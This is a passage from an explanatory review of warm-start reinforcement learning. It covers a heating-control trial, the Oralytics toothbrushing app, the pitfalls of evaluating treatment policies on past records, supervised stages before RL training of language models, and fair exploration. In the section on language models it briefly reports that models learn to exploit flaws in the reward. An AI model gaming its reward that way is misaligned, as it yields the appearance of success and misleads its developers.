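Mulayim and colleagues ran their own trial in a 1920s house in West Lafayette, Indiana, heated by a heat pump with electric backup. They compared a learning agent called Ibex-RL with model predictive control (MPC), a standard engineering method. An MPC controller uses a fitted model of the building to plan the next 24 hours of heating, carries out the first hour of the plan and then plans again. Ibex-RL plans the same way but also keeps adjusting its model and priorities as data come in.

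Both use a simple model of how the house warms and cools:

C × (change in T per hour) = (T_m − T)/R_m + (T_out − T)/R_out + heating + other heat gains

T is the indoor temperature, T_out the outdoor temperature and T_m the temperature of the walls and floors. C is the heat needed to warm the house by one degree, and the two R values measure how slowly heat passes to the walls and to the outdoors.

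For its warm start, Ibex-RL used a month of the ordinary thermostat's records to learn the building model and priorities that best reproduced the thermostat's behavior. However, the thermostat had kept the house at a nearly constant temperature, so the records showed little about how fast the house cools. In the agent's initial model, a house at 20°C with no sun and 0°C outside starts to cool at 2.7°C an hour when the heating stops. The rate is 1.4°C an hour in the MPC model, which Mulayim and colleagues fitted to records with nightly temperature changes.

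The occupants wanted 18°C from midnight to 6 a.m. and 20°C for the rest of the day. Both controllers could change only the thermostat setting, and a separate rule blocked settings below 17°C.

| | Ordinary thermostat | MPC | Ibex-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2022 to April 2023 | February to March 2023 | January to February 2025 |
| Usable days | 65 | 23 | 23 |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9°C | 19.1°C | 18.3°C |
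| Energy saved, adjusted for weather | – | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| Energy saved, adjusted for weather and indoor temperature | – | 11.3% | 8.0% |
| Predicted share of people dissatisfied with the temperature | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

Mulayim and colleagues estimate that the agent got past its cold start within one or two days. After imitation, it gave almost no weight to keeping the house at the right temperature, so it let the house get cold on the first day. The team had set it to update every two hours that day instead of every night, and the weight on temperature rose quickly. An occupant reported discomfort on the second day.

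Two more reports came three weeks into the trial. Both times the thermostat setting and the room were at 18°C, as the occupants had requested for that hour, so those reports are harder to blame on learning. The house stayed cooler under Ibex-RL than under MPC throughout, partly because the MPC controller recalculated its penalty for discomfort every 12 hours, while the agent's reward used a fixed penalty that the team had set by hand.

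Ibex-RL saved slightly more energy than MPC before adjustment for indoor temperature, but part of its saving came from keeping the house cooler. After adjustment, its saving fell by more than half and MPC saved slightly more. Neither difference between the two was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for Ibex-RL's 20.9% saving runs from about 3% to 38%.

The agent's model also got worse in one respect, and by the end it implied that sunshine cools the house. This probably happened for two reasons. The agent never tried unusual settings to learn about the building, which spared the occupants some discomfort but made the data uninformative. The thermostat also used its own sensor to decide when to heat, so the heat pump often used a different amount of power than the agent had planned. Most of the agent's learned values were still changing when the month ended.

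Mulayim and colleagues estimate that setting up Ibex-RL in another house would take six engineer-days, compared with nine for MPC. Both totals include four days for sensors and the thermostat connection. The estimate for the agent's other two days comes partly from a simulated building. In the trial, developing the agent took about 45 student-days, and the house-specific work for MPC took about 40. Failed connections and sensors interrupted the agent five times, for a total of about seven days, and each repair took half a day to two days. Even one engineer-day could cost over $1,000, which is several years of energy savings in a typical home.

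These interruptions matter more for a learning agent than for a fixed controller. If a command never reaches the thermostat but the agent records it as carried out, the agent learns from an action that was never taken. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setting back from the thermostat before using the data.

The trial has no proper control for the learning agent. Its baseline comes from two winters earlier, and the weather adjustment can't correct for changes in the occupants' habits or the equipment. A better design would alternate the controllers every few days in the same winter, as the team did with MPC and the ordinary thermostat. A trial in one house also can't show how much savings or discomfort vary between houses, which a company would need to know before installing the agent in thousands of homes.

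Newer designs try to make continuous learning in the building safe. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a controller that learns every night on a device in the building, without a simulator. Much like the repairs for unlearning in simulated benchmarks, it keeps the learner close to earlier behaviour and corrects the critic's values. It also adds fixed safety limits.

### A toothbrushing app that learns when to send a prompt

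An agent in a health app has even less time to learn, because each person uses the app for a few weeks or months. Researchers have run trials of learning agents that time prompts or adjust support for physical activity, weight loss, medication, chronic pain and cannabis use. Gazi and colleagues cite five trials published in 2024 and 2025 as promising. Oralytics, an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth, is a useful case because its designers have described the algorithm and its failures in detail.

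*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports on the first trial, which enrolled 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles between September 2023 and July 2024. Each participant had an electric toothbrush that recorded brushing and an app that could send prompts. Twice a day for 70 days, the algorithm decided whether to send one. A prompt could contain a question, feedback on earlier brushing, or a chance to win a gift for the participant or a charity.

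The algorithm is a contextual bandit, so it doesn't plan ahead. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) explains that the trial was too small to train a full reinforcement learning agent. Instead, the designers adjusted the reward, which is based on seconds of good brushing, to account for a prompt's effect on later days.

To choose, the algorithm uses a form of Thompson sampling, a method that turns uncertainty into exploration:

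1. It describes the participant's situation with four variables: morning or evening, recent brushing, how many prompts the participant received in the past week, and whether they opened the app the day before.
2. It estimates how much a prompt would improve brushing in that situation, and how uncertain the estimate is.
3. It turns the estimate into a probability of sending the prompt. Ordinary Thompson sampling uses the probability that the prompt helps. Oralytics uses a smoother version so that the trial would give similar results if somebody repeated it.
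4. It decides at random with that probability.
5. Every Sunday, it updates its estimates with the data from all participants.

If the algorithm is unsure whether a prompt helps, it sends one about half the time. As evidence builds up, it sends prompts more often in situations where they help and less often elsewhere.

The designers set the first estimates from pilot data. They expected prompts to have no effect on average unless the participant had opened the app the day before, in which case the expected benefit was 53 points, where a point is roughly a second of brushing. For example, consider a morning decision for a participant who has recently been brushing for about 100 seconds and receiving prompts 45% of the time. If they opened the app the day before, the estimated benefit has a standard deviation of 59 points, and an ordinary Thompson sampler would send a prompt 82% of the time.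 If they didn't, it would send one 50% of the time. The pilot therefore influenced the first decisions, but the estimates were uncertain enough for the trial's own data to change them.

One participant's data would have been too noisy for the algorithm to learn from alone. In the pilot data, random variation in the reward had a standard deviation of about 62 points per decision. Over a participant's trial of 140 decisions, half of them with a prompt, the standard error for the effect of a prompt is 10.5 points, which is too large to reliably detect a 10-point benefit. Combining the data of 72 participants reduces the standard error to 1.2 points, if prompts affect everyone equally.

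Trella and colleagues tested whether pooling was worthwhile even though participants differ. They built a simulator from the data of the 72 participants whose records were usable and simulated the trial 500 times with each approach. Pooling did no harm on the measures they compared, but it helped little. Average brushing was 69.7 seconds with one shared policy and 69.4 with separate ones, and the results for the participant at the 25th percentile were almost identical.

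### What went wrong in the app trials

Every morning the algorithm sent each phone a schedule of prompts for the next 70 days, in case later updates failed. Trella and colleagues also decided how to respond to each kind of failure before the trial began.

| Failure | Response | Days | Participants affected each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm's service stopped working | The phone used the last schedule it had received | 4 | 23 or 24 |
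| The service couldn't read its database to make a schedule | It sent each prompt with a probability of 50% | 3 | 1 to 5 |
| Data on app use were missing | It stored the data but didn't learn from them | 8 | 1 |

*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares the Oralytics trial with MiWaves, a trial of an app for reducing cannabis use. In both trials, the team checked whether the algorithm was sending far too many or too few prompts, or using probabilities outside fixed limits, and found neither problem. The faults were in the software around it. Early in the Oralytics trial, staff noticed that very few people had any prompts scheduled, because another program had sent out blank schedules instead of waiting for the real ones. On the first day of MiWaves, the system gave one participant the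 decision meant for another.

Random choice is an acceptable fallback for toothbrushing prompts, where a wrong prompt does little harm, but not for a drug pump.

### Whether the algorithm learned, and whether it helped

An algorithm that explores at random can appear, by chance, to have learned something. Trella and colleagues checked for this in 16 situations. For each one, they changed the simulator so that prompts had no benefit there, simulated the trial 500 times and recorded the algorithm's estimates. If its estimates in the real trial resembled the simulated ones, the apparent learning was probably due to chance.

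In one situation, the algorithm appeared to have learned that prompts helped. It was evening, and the participant had been brushing for only about 28 seconds, had been receiving few prompts, and hadn't opened the app the day before. In the morning example above, where the participant brushed for about 100 seconds and had opened the app, the algorithm learned that prompts didn't help, although the pilot data had suggested a large benefit. In a third situation, the estimates rose steadily through the trial, but simulated trials in which prompts had no benefit produced similar curves. Without this check, the team might have designed the next version around a pattern that came from chance.

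The simulator assumes that a prompt never makes anyone brush less, so it can't show whether prompts annoyed some people into brushing worse.

Trella and colleagues left the trial's main health analysis to separate work. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) later identified a problem that the algorithm could not fix, because it could choose whether to send a prompt but not when. The app timed its prompts by the usual brushing times that people gave when they enrolled, and those times never changed. In 47.6% of the 1,808 half-day periods with both a prompt and brushing, the person had brushed before the prompt. Those prompts came too late to affect that brushing, so the algorithm was learning the average effect of useful and useless prompts combined.

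In the second Oralytics trial, now under way, the app learns when each person is likely to brush and sends a prompt with a fixed probability of 50%. It starts with estimates from the first trial's data and adjusts them to each person over the first seven days. Among the first 20 people to finish, the learned time fell within the three hours before brushing in 58.8% of periods, compared with 48.8% for the times people had given. This comparison may overstate the benefit of learned times, because a prompt that persuades someone to brush also makes its timing look right. For people with irregular routines, learned times can do worse than the fixed times they gave.

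Neither set of results shows that a learning agent improves health. *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*, the registry entry for the first trial, describes a single group in which everyone used the same system and knew they were using it. Whether a person got a prompt at each time was random, so the trial can compare prompts with no prompts. But nobody received prompts from a fixed rule, such as a coin toss, so the trial can't directly compare such a rule with a learning agent. The second trial has a control group. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, a copy of its registration, lists a planned enrolment of 230 and an end date of September 2027.

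### Earlier users and imaginary ones

Oralytics follows earlier work that used data from a previous study to choose the starting point for new users. *Effective Warm Start for the Online Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning based mHealth Intervention* (Zhu and Liao, 2017) applied this idea to HeartSteps, an app that encourages people to walk more. The usual method sent suggestions at random for the first five or ten decisions to collect data, and Zhu and Liao feared that users would give up on the app during that period. Their agent begins with the policy from the earlier study and also trains on its data. All 1,680 earlier records count as a single observation, so after ten decisions for the new user they carry only 9% of the weight.

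They tested this on 50 simulated users. After 30 decisions, the policy earned an average reward of 1,393, about 5% more than the 1,326 earned by an agent that started with ten random decisions. This reward measures how well the resulting policy would do over thousands of later decisions, not how the first 30 felt to a user. The simulated new users were also nearly identical to the earlier ones, but real groups of users can differ a lot.

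When there is no earlier study to learn from, an agent can be trained on simulated people. *Using Cognitive Models to Train Warm Start Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a position paper with two case studies, proposes training the agent on psychologists' models of how people think and behave before it interacts with real users. The approach depends on the accuracy of these models. If a model assumes that people never tire of reminders, the agent will learn to send too many.

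### Why treatment decisions are harder to test

An unwanted prompt briefly irritates someone, but a wrong dose of a blood-pressure drug in intensive care can kill a patient within hours, so no hospital would let an untrained agent choose doses at random. Even conservative exploration doesn't protect individual patients. Researchers therefore mostly train and evaluate treatment policies on past records, though a policy that looks excellent in this evaluation can still be dangerous.

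One reason is that doctors give stronger treatment to sicker patients. In an invented example, 10,000 patients receive either a low or a high dose of a drug. The high dose makes no difference in mild cases but saves lives in severe ones.

| | Died on low dose | Died on high dose |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 mild cases | 380 of 7,600 (5%) | 20 of 400 (5%) |
| 2,000 severe cases | 90 of 200 (45%) | 540 of 1,800 (30%) |
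| All patients | 470 of 7,800 (6%) | 560 of 2,200 (25%) |

Overall, 10.3% of these patients died. Suppose a new policy gives everyone the low dose. This would raise the death rate to 13%, because 900 of the 2,000 severe cases would die. But an evaluator who looks only at patients whose treatment matched the policy would find a death rate of 6% and wrongly conclude that the policy would save hundreds of lives.

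If the records show how severe each case was, the evaluator can avoid the mistake by comparing cases of similar severity. But the evaluator can't do this for a factor that nobody recorded, like kidney function in the earlier example. Testing on the same records used for training therefore can't reveal the error.

Even with complete records, few patients will have had the new policy's treatment at every step, which is also a problem in safe policy improvement. If doctors adjust a drug every four hours for three days and the policy agrees with 80% of their decisions, 1.8% of patients will match the policy throughout, or 90 in a database of 5,000. If 15% of those 90 died, the 95% confidence interval for the policy's death rate runs from about 8% to 22%. More elaborate methods narrow the interval by also using partial matches or a fitted model of how patients respond, but they add assumptions,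 and the model is least reliable for treatments that doctors rarely chose.

Searching for the best policy makes this worse. Suppose a team trains 20 policies, each with a true death rate of 15%, and evaluates each on a different set of 90 patients. On average, the best of the 20 will appear to have a death rate of about 8% by luck alone. If the team reports only that policy, it will seem to cut deaths by almost half. Testing the policy once on records not used to choose it would correct this error, but not the one caused by missing variables.

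The app trials produce much better records for this purpose. Oralytics decided at random, with known probabilities, whether to send each prompt. An evaluator can therefore weight the data correctly, and no unrecorded judgement affected who received a prompt. Hospitals could get similar records by randomising between treatments that doctors consider equally good. Those records would cover only a small part of the decisions a treatment policy has to make, and none of the choices that doctors already believe to be harmful.

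A test on past records also evaluates only a fixed policy. If the agent kept learning at the bedside, its first updates would change the policy, and the records can't show whether it would get worse before it got better.

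## Training runs of language models

Unlike hospitals, language-model developers can compare training with and without a warm start, because a model's early mistakes are only wrong answers to practice questions.

Here the policy is the language model. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. An episode ends when the model finishes its answer. If the question is a maths problem, a program compares the final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

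Many developers run a short supervised stage on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. They call this stage a "cold start", though it is a warm start. Usage varies, and *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term for reinforcement learning with no supervised stage.

### Why a model may have nothing to learn from

Most recent work uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each question, and the algorithm gives each answer an advantage:

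advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 2 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A model that is right once in 1,000 attempts gets a mix of right and wrong answers on only about one question in 63. At much lower success rates, it almost never gets a correct answer to learn from, like the agent at the keypad.

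The answer must also be formatted correctly, because the checking program reads it from a fixed place, such as a box at the end. A model that searches the web must write its requests in a format the search software accepts. Some developers add a small reward for correct formatting, which a model can receive even when its answer is wrong.

Developers used early supervision to solve the cold-start problem before that name became common. *STEER*, a 2023 paper on rewriting text in different styles, started from a paraphrasing model whose output usually had little style of any kind, so reinforcement learning had almost nothing to reward. *STEER* therefore trained the model on generated examples that had passed a quality filter before letting it learn from its own attempts.

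### The supervised stage, step by step

The best-documented case comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe two models built on the same pretrained model, which has 671 billion parameters. R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning alone, while R1 had a supervised stage first. For R1, the team worked as follows:

1. They gathered thousands of varied questions.
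2. R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each.
3. They kept the solutions that had a correct final answer and were readable, and removed those that repeated themselves or mixed languages.
4. People rewrote some of these solutions in a natural, conversational style. A language model rewrote the rest to match, and people checked the results.
5. They fine-tuned the pretrained model to predict each token of the finished examples, which is behaviour cloning applied to text.
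6. They started reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned model.

R1 later went through a second supervised stage with about 800,000 examples, and then more reinforcement learning to make it helpful and harmless.

The examples for R1's warm start came from R1-Zero, which first had to go through the cold start itself. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, generating 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million answers in total.

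Sources give different reasons for the cold-start stage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the stage teaches the model the format and prevents unstable training that ends in repetitive loops or mixed languages. It adds that developers keep the dataset small so that it doesn't fix the model's style of reasoning too early. Guo and colleagues call their motive "primarily product-driven", because users prefer reasoning that reads like a person thinking aloud. They also acknowledge that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

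### Two models from the same starting point

R1-Zero learned without the supervised stage. Its score on AIME 2024, a 30-question American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The table compares R1-Zero with R1 at three points.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after the supervised stage | R1 after its first reinforcement learning | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
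| CNMO 2024 (Chinese competition maths) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces (programming contest rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 2029 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 83.3% |

The supervised stage gave R1 a jumpstart of about 43 points on AIME, but little of that advantage remained at the end of training. The finished R1 beat R1-Zero by the equivalent of about half a question on AIME and scored lower on CNMO and GPQA. It scored much higher in programming and in following instructions.

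Guo and colleagues argue that supervised examples can limit a model, because solutions written by people often leave out the checking and reconsidering that a model needs to learn. R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on CNMO and GPQA, which fits this view but doesn't prove it, because the two models differ in other ways. R1 also received a reward for staying in one language, which slightly lowered its performance. R1-Zero's scores jumped after 8,200 steps, when the team doubled the model's maximum answer length, while R1 kept the shorter limit in its first round of reinforcement learning.

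R1-Zero also started from a pretrained model. Its pretraining covered 14.8 trillion tokens, including a large amount of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. If all questions were equally hard, about 93% of groups of 16 answers would contain both right and wrong ones at a success rate of 15.6%.

In early experiments, reinforcement learning alone didn't improve the AIME scores of models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve. Size isn't the only factor, though, because a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics later learned over about 10,000 steps. For a 32-billion-parameter model, training on R1's worked solutions gave much better results than reinforcement learning alone.

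### A run that rose and then collapsed

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *InftyThink+*. They trained models to reason in rounds. The model ends each round by writing a summary, and its input for the next round is only the question and that summary, which keeps the input short.

Their supervised stage teaches this unusual format. They took a public set of about 114,000 worked solutions and split each one at paragraph breaks into pieces of at most 6,000 tokens. Another language model summarised each piece using only that piece and the previous summary, because the trained model would have only these to work from. They then fine-tuned on the result for three passes, making this stage much larger than DeepSeek's.

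The stage before reinforcement learning taught the format but little about how to use it. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 29.5% on AIME 2024 after this stage and 50.9% after reinforcement learning. Replacing the model's summaries with another model's raised the score to 32.4% before reinforcement learning but lowered it to 48.4% afterwards. Reinforcement learning had taught the model to write summaries that it could use better than the other model's.

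They then left out the supervised stage and kept every other setting the same. Reward and accuracy on three maths tests rose during the first half of training and then fell sharply, while the model's choice of tokens became increasingly random. A second run with identical settings collapsed in the same way. Training stayed steady when the supervised stage was included.

The cold-start stage seems to have prevented an instability that built up during training, not a lack of reward at the start. Yan, Jiang and colleagues instead blame sparse and noisy rewards, because a model without the stage rarely writes valid summaries. Their explanation doesn't fit the results well, because the model without the stage improved for half of the run and so was getting useful rewards. They also label that run as ordinary one-pass reasoning, which needs no summaries.

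The supervised stage doesn't prevent every collapse. In another experiment, the team reduced the reward for correct answers that took more rounds. Training stayed stable in the standard version, where a correct answer in three rounds earned 0.84. In a harsher version, where it earned 0.6, accuracy collapsed near the end of training on all three tests.

### Why about half of the teams skip it

Developers of web-research agents, which search the web over many steps to answer a question, are split on whether to use a supervised training stage. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* covers work from February to September 2025. Of the 15 systems in its main comparison of training methods, eight used a supervised stage and seven didn't.

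Whether to include the stage seems to depend partly on how hard the task is for the untrained model. Search-R1, which skips it, uses existing question sets and a prompt that explains how to request a search and where to put the answer. WebSailor's questions require long chains of searches with no obvious route to the answer, so early rewards are extremely rare. WebSailor compares training with and without the stage, and the model that had it performed much better at the end of training.

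Other teams that used the stage reported faster learning and fewer early collapses. But each team tested the stage on its own task, and teams that had already decided to use it had a reason to look for benefits. The survey lists two open questions: how long the stage should last and how to decide when to stop it.

### What a small amount of supervision can cost

Supervised training can also damage abilities unrelated to the new task. In *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2026) adapted a seven-billion-parameter image-and-text model to three tasks: captioning photographs, solving geometry problems and describing chest X-rays. They tested reinforcement learning alone and after supervised training on either a tenth of the training data (about 540 images for the X-ray task) or one full pass through it.

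The table shows the X-ray results. The first column measures how many of the model's words also appear in the reference reports, and the others measure general abilities.

| Training | Word overlap | Reasoning across subjects (MMMU) | Understanding images (MME) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 51.2% | 2,333 | 62.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.12 | 50.4% | 2,315 | 61.9% |
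| 0.1 epoch of supervision first | 0.27 | 47.4% | 1,989 | 57.9% |
| 1 epoch of supervision first | 0.34 | 43.1% | 1,711 | 55.1% |
| The paper's own method | 0.33 | 50.1% | 2,321 | 62.9% |

Reinforcement learning alone taught the model almost nothing about X-rays because the model knew too little to write answers that earned a reward, a clear case of the cold-start problem. Even the short supervised stage more than doubled the word overlap, but it also lowered all four measures of general ability, including a second instruction-following score that the table leaves out. Across the three tasks, 11 of 12 general-ability scores ended below those of the original model, and the reinforcement learning that followed didn't restore them. The losses were smallest for geometry.

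Yan, Yang and colleagues call the damage irreversible, but they tried to repair it only with reinforcement learning on the same narrow task. Including general examples might have limited the damage. DeepSeek's second supervised stage included about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks.

Their own method avoids most of the damage without a separate supervised stage. It resembles Jump-Start, with the correct answer in place of the guide policy. At first, the model sees the whole answer and only has to end it. It then sees less and less of the answer, until it has to write all of it after about 6% of the training examples. Answers also have to match the reference more closely as training proceeds. The method kept the general scores close to the original model's, but each step took 56% more computing time than with standard GRPO.

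The word-overlap score is a poor measure of whether the X-ray descriptions are medically correct. A description that left out the "no" in "no fluid in the lungs" would score only slightly lower.

### Where the comparison with critical domains ends

The early errors in these runs used computing time but didn't reach any users. When the run without a supervised stage collapsed, Yan, Jiang and colleagues could repeat it to see whether it would collapse again, which the operator of an occupied building or a clinic can't do.

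An agent that searches the live web while it trains is a partial exception, because its requests reach other people's servers. The survey of research agents describes a system called ZeroSearch, which replaces the search engine with a simulated one during training. Its developers did this to save money, but it also keeps an untrained agent's mistakes off other people's servers.

Rewards also come faster than in drug therapy, because a program can check a maths answer in seconds. Guo and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning is much less reliable when nobody can check answers by a fixed rule, because models learn to exploit flaws in the reward. For such tasks, the team relied on supervised data and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

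These studies also set no minimum standard for the model's first attempts, whereas in a critical domain an existing controller would provide one. After its supervised stage, R1 still got 41% of the AIME questions wrong.

The loss of general ability is a more direct warning for critical domains because a test on the usual cases wouldn't reveal it, just as it wouldn't reveal poor handling of emergencies that are rare in a hospital's old records. Yan, Yang and colleagues found the loss only because they also tested abilities they hadn't trained.

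## Fair reinforcement learning: whether the remedies carry over

Most of the studies so far report one overall number, such as total regret or average success. That number can improve while one group bears most of the early losses. Fair reinforcement learning adds an explicit condition on how the agent treats individuals or groups, and a warm start that works well on average can still violate it.

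### Three conditions

One condition forbids the agent from favouring a worse action. Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to a firm that is hiring. The state describes the workforce and the pool of applicants, each action is a choice of applicants to target, and the reward is the effect on productivity. Let Q\*(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The rule is:

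if Q\*(s, a) ≥ Q\*(s, a′), the agent must choose a with at least as high a probability as a′

The rule compares long-term values because a firm may hire from an unfamiliar group at some loss this year and have a stronger workforce later. A rule based on immediate reward would forbid such hiring.

This condition protects people only when the actions are choices between people. In a clinic the actions are treatments, and a rule that treats two drugs fairly does not protect the patients. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, also distinguish fairness to the options from fairness to the groups that receive them.

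Demographic parity requires that members of two groups get equally good outcomes on average, while equality of opportunity requires this only for the qualified members. *Fairness with Dynamics* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2019) extends both parity conditions to sequences of decisions. It measures the decision-maker's reward (a bank's profit) separately from the individual's outcome (whether the applicant was offered a loan).

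Welfare conditions combine all users' scores into one number that gives extra weight to those who do badly. The survey *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Reuel and Ma, 2024) describes a common version that sorts the scores from worst to best and gives the worst the largest weight. Suppose three tenants have comfort scores of 3, 9 and 9 under one heating policy and 6, 7 and 7 under another. The first policy has the higher total (21 against 20). With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, however, the first scores 6.0 and the second 6.5, so the agent should choose the second, which is better for the least comfortable tenant.

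These conditions can conflict. If 60 of 100 loan applicants in one group and 30 of 100 in another would repay, a bank that lends to exactly those 90 people satisfies equality of opportunity but breaks demographic parity, because it accepts 60% of one group and 30% of the other. To accept 45% of each, it would have to refuse 15 people in the first group who would repay and lend to 15 in the second who wouldn't. Reuel and Ma found that researchers often pick a definition without much justification, and that some definitions are mutually exclusive.

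### A fair final policy and a fair learning period

An agent in a clinic might test a poor treatment on 50 patients, all from one group, and then give everyone the best treatment available. Its final policy could satisfy all of these conditions, but those 50 patients would have received worse care while it learned.

Reuel and Ma report that researchers have often treated fairness as a goal for the end of learning. They identify fairness throughout learning as a research gap, especially for systems that never stop learning. Jabbari and colleagues had already argued for requiring fairness throughout, because a long learning process may be very unfair to the people it learns from. They also saw no easy way to exempt a small share of decisions, since exempting 1% could leave a group that makes up 1% of the population with no protection.

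### Who bears the early losses

The outcome in the clinic example is plausible because minimising total regret pushes an algorithm toward it. Baek and Farias show this with a small bandit problem, recast here as a clinic. Two groups of patients of equal size, A and B, can both receive a shared treatment, and each group also has its own treatment. The shared treatment is worth 0 on average, A's own treatment 0.5 and B's own 0.7. The clinic knows the values of the two separate treatments but not the shared one, so it has to try the shared treatment on someone to learn its value.

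1. A classic lower bound says that any algorithm that does reasonably well in every environment must try an inferior treatment about 2 ln(T)/gap² times over T patients. The gap is how much worse the treatment is than the patient's best option. For group A this comes to 8 ln(T) trials, and for group B to 4.1 ln(T).
2. Results from one group also inform the other, so 8 ln(T) trials are enough for both. Group A sets this number, because a smaller gap is harder to detect.
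3. Each trial costs a patient in group A 0.5 points and a patient in group B 0.7. The cheapest plan is therefore to run practically all the trials on group A.
4. Group A would have needed exactly this many trials on its own, so it gains nothing from sharing a clinic with group B, which gets the answer for free.

Baek and Farias prove this for any number of groups and options, if one group's best option is worse than every other group's. They call this group the most disadvantaged. For 3,000 patients, the long-run formulas give the following losses.

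| Points lost | Each group learns alone | Lowest total loss | Nash bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 32 | 32 | 24 |
| Group B | 23 | 0 | 11 |
| Total | 55 | 32 | 35 |

A standard optimistic algorithm can produce this outcome without anyone intending it. It gives a patient the shared treatment when its optimistic estimate of that treatment exceeds the value of the patient's own treatment. The estimate rises slowly while nobody receives the shared treatment. When it passes 0.5, a patient in group A gets the treatment and the new result lowers the estimate, so it hardly ever reaches the 0.7 at which a patient in group B would get it. In a simulation with 3,000 arrivals, averaged over 500 runs, group B's losses almost stopped growing after about 200 arrivals.

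Group A is no worse off than it would be alone, so the complaint is about how the groups divide the benefit of learning together. Baek and Farias say that whether the division is undesirable depends on the application. The conflict also disappears if the shared treatment is group A's best option, because group A's ordinary care then reveals the treatment's value without making anyone worse off.

Their alternative treats the division as a negotiation. Each group's fallback is its loss when it learns alone, and its gain is the reduction from that level. The economist John Nash showed in 1950 that only one way of dividing gains satisfies four requirements:

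- No other division makes one party better off without making another worse off.
- Parties in identical positions get identical gains.
- The units in which each party measures its gain don't matter.
- Removing options that nobody chose doesn't change the result.

The solution divides the trials so that the product of the two groups' gains is as large as possible. In the example, group B takes about a quarter of the trials, and group A saves 8 points while group B saves 11. The total loss rises from 32 to 35.

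Baek and Farias turn this into an algorithm that recalculates the ideal division as each patient arrives. If some option looks worth exploring and the patient's group has had less than its share of the trials, the patient gets that option. Otherwise the patient gets the option that currently looks best. In the simulation, its total regret was 4.7% higher than the ordinary algorithm's.

The loss from dividing fairly can be larger in other problems. Across 500 random problems with three groups, the fair division lost a median of 7% of the savings from learning together, and with 50 groups it lost only 1.5%. In problems designed to be lopsided, it lost between 33% and 52%.

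### Warfarin doses

Baek and Farias also applied the method to warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies up to tenfold between patients. They used records of 5,700 patients from nine countries. Doctors had found the right dose for each patient by trial and error. The agent chooses a low dose (under 3 mg a day), a medium one (3 to 7 mg) or a high one, based on the patient's age, weight, genetic variants and use of another drug, but not race. The reward is 1 if the dose category is right.

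Baek and Farias fitted a model to past records, treated it as the truth and calculated each group's long-run regret. No patient received a dose from the algorithm. The table leaves out a common factor, the logarithm of the number of patients. The paper identifies the three racial groups only as A, B and C.

| Long-run regret | Race A | Race B | Race C | All races | Under 70 | 70 and over | All ages |
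|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 25.6 | 74.8 | 78.6 | 179.1 | 164.7 | 78.0 | 242.8 |
| Lowest total regret | 1.9 | 5.6 | 71.1 | 78.6 | 151.6 | 23.2 | 174.8 |
| Nash bargaining | 0.0 | 25.4 | 54.0 | 79.4 | 149.3 | 29.3 | 178.7 |

Learning together cuts the total regret of the racial groups by more than half, but the lowest-regret policy gives little of the benefit to group C, which gains 7.6 while group B gains 69.2. Nash bargaining more than triples group C's gain, to 24.6, and raises total regret by only 1%. It helps less with the age groups, where it raises the gain of patients under 70 from 13.1 to 15.4 and lowers the two groups' combined gain by about 6%.

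One unit of regret is one extra patient in the wrong dose category. Applied to 5,700 patients, the formula gives about 680 extra patients in the wrong category under the lowest-regret policy, including 615 in group C. Under Nash bargaining, it gives about 687, including 467 in group C. The formula describes the long run, so these figures are only a rough guide to scale.

The bargaining solution is also open to dispute. Group A's losses fall from almost none to none, while group B's more than quadruple. Group C still bears two-thirds of the total. The method balances proportional gains, so it doesn't equalise losses, and a hospital that wanted equal risk for each patient would need a different rule. The figures are group totals, so a larger group will tend to have a larger figure even if its members face the same risk.

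### How one group's presence changes another's losses

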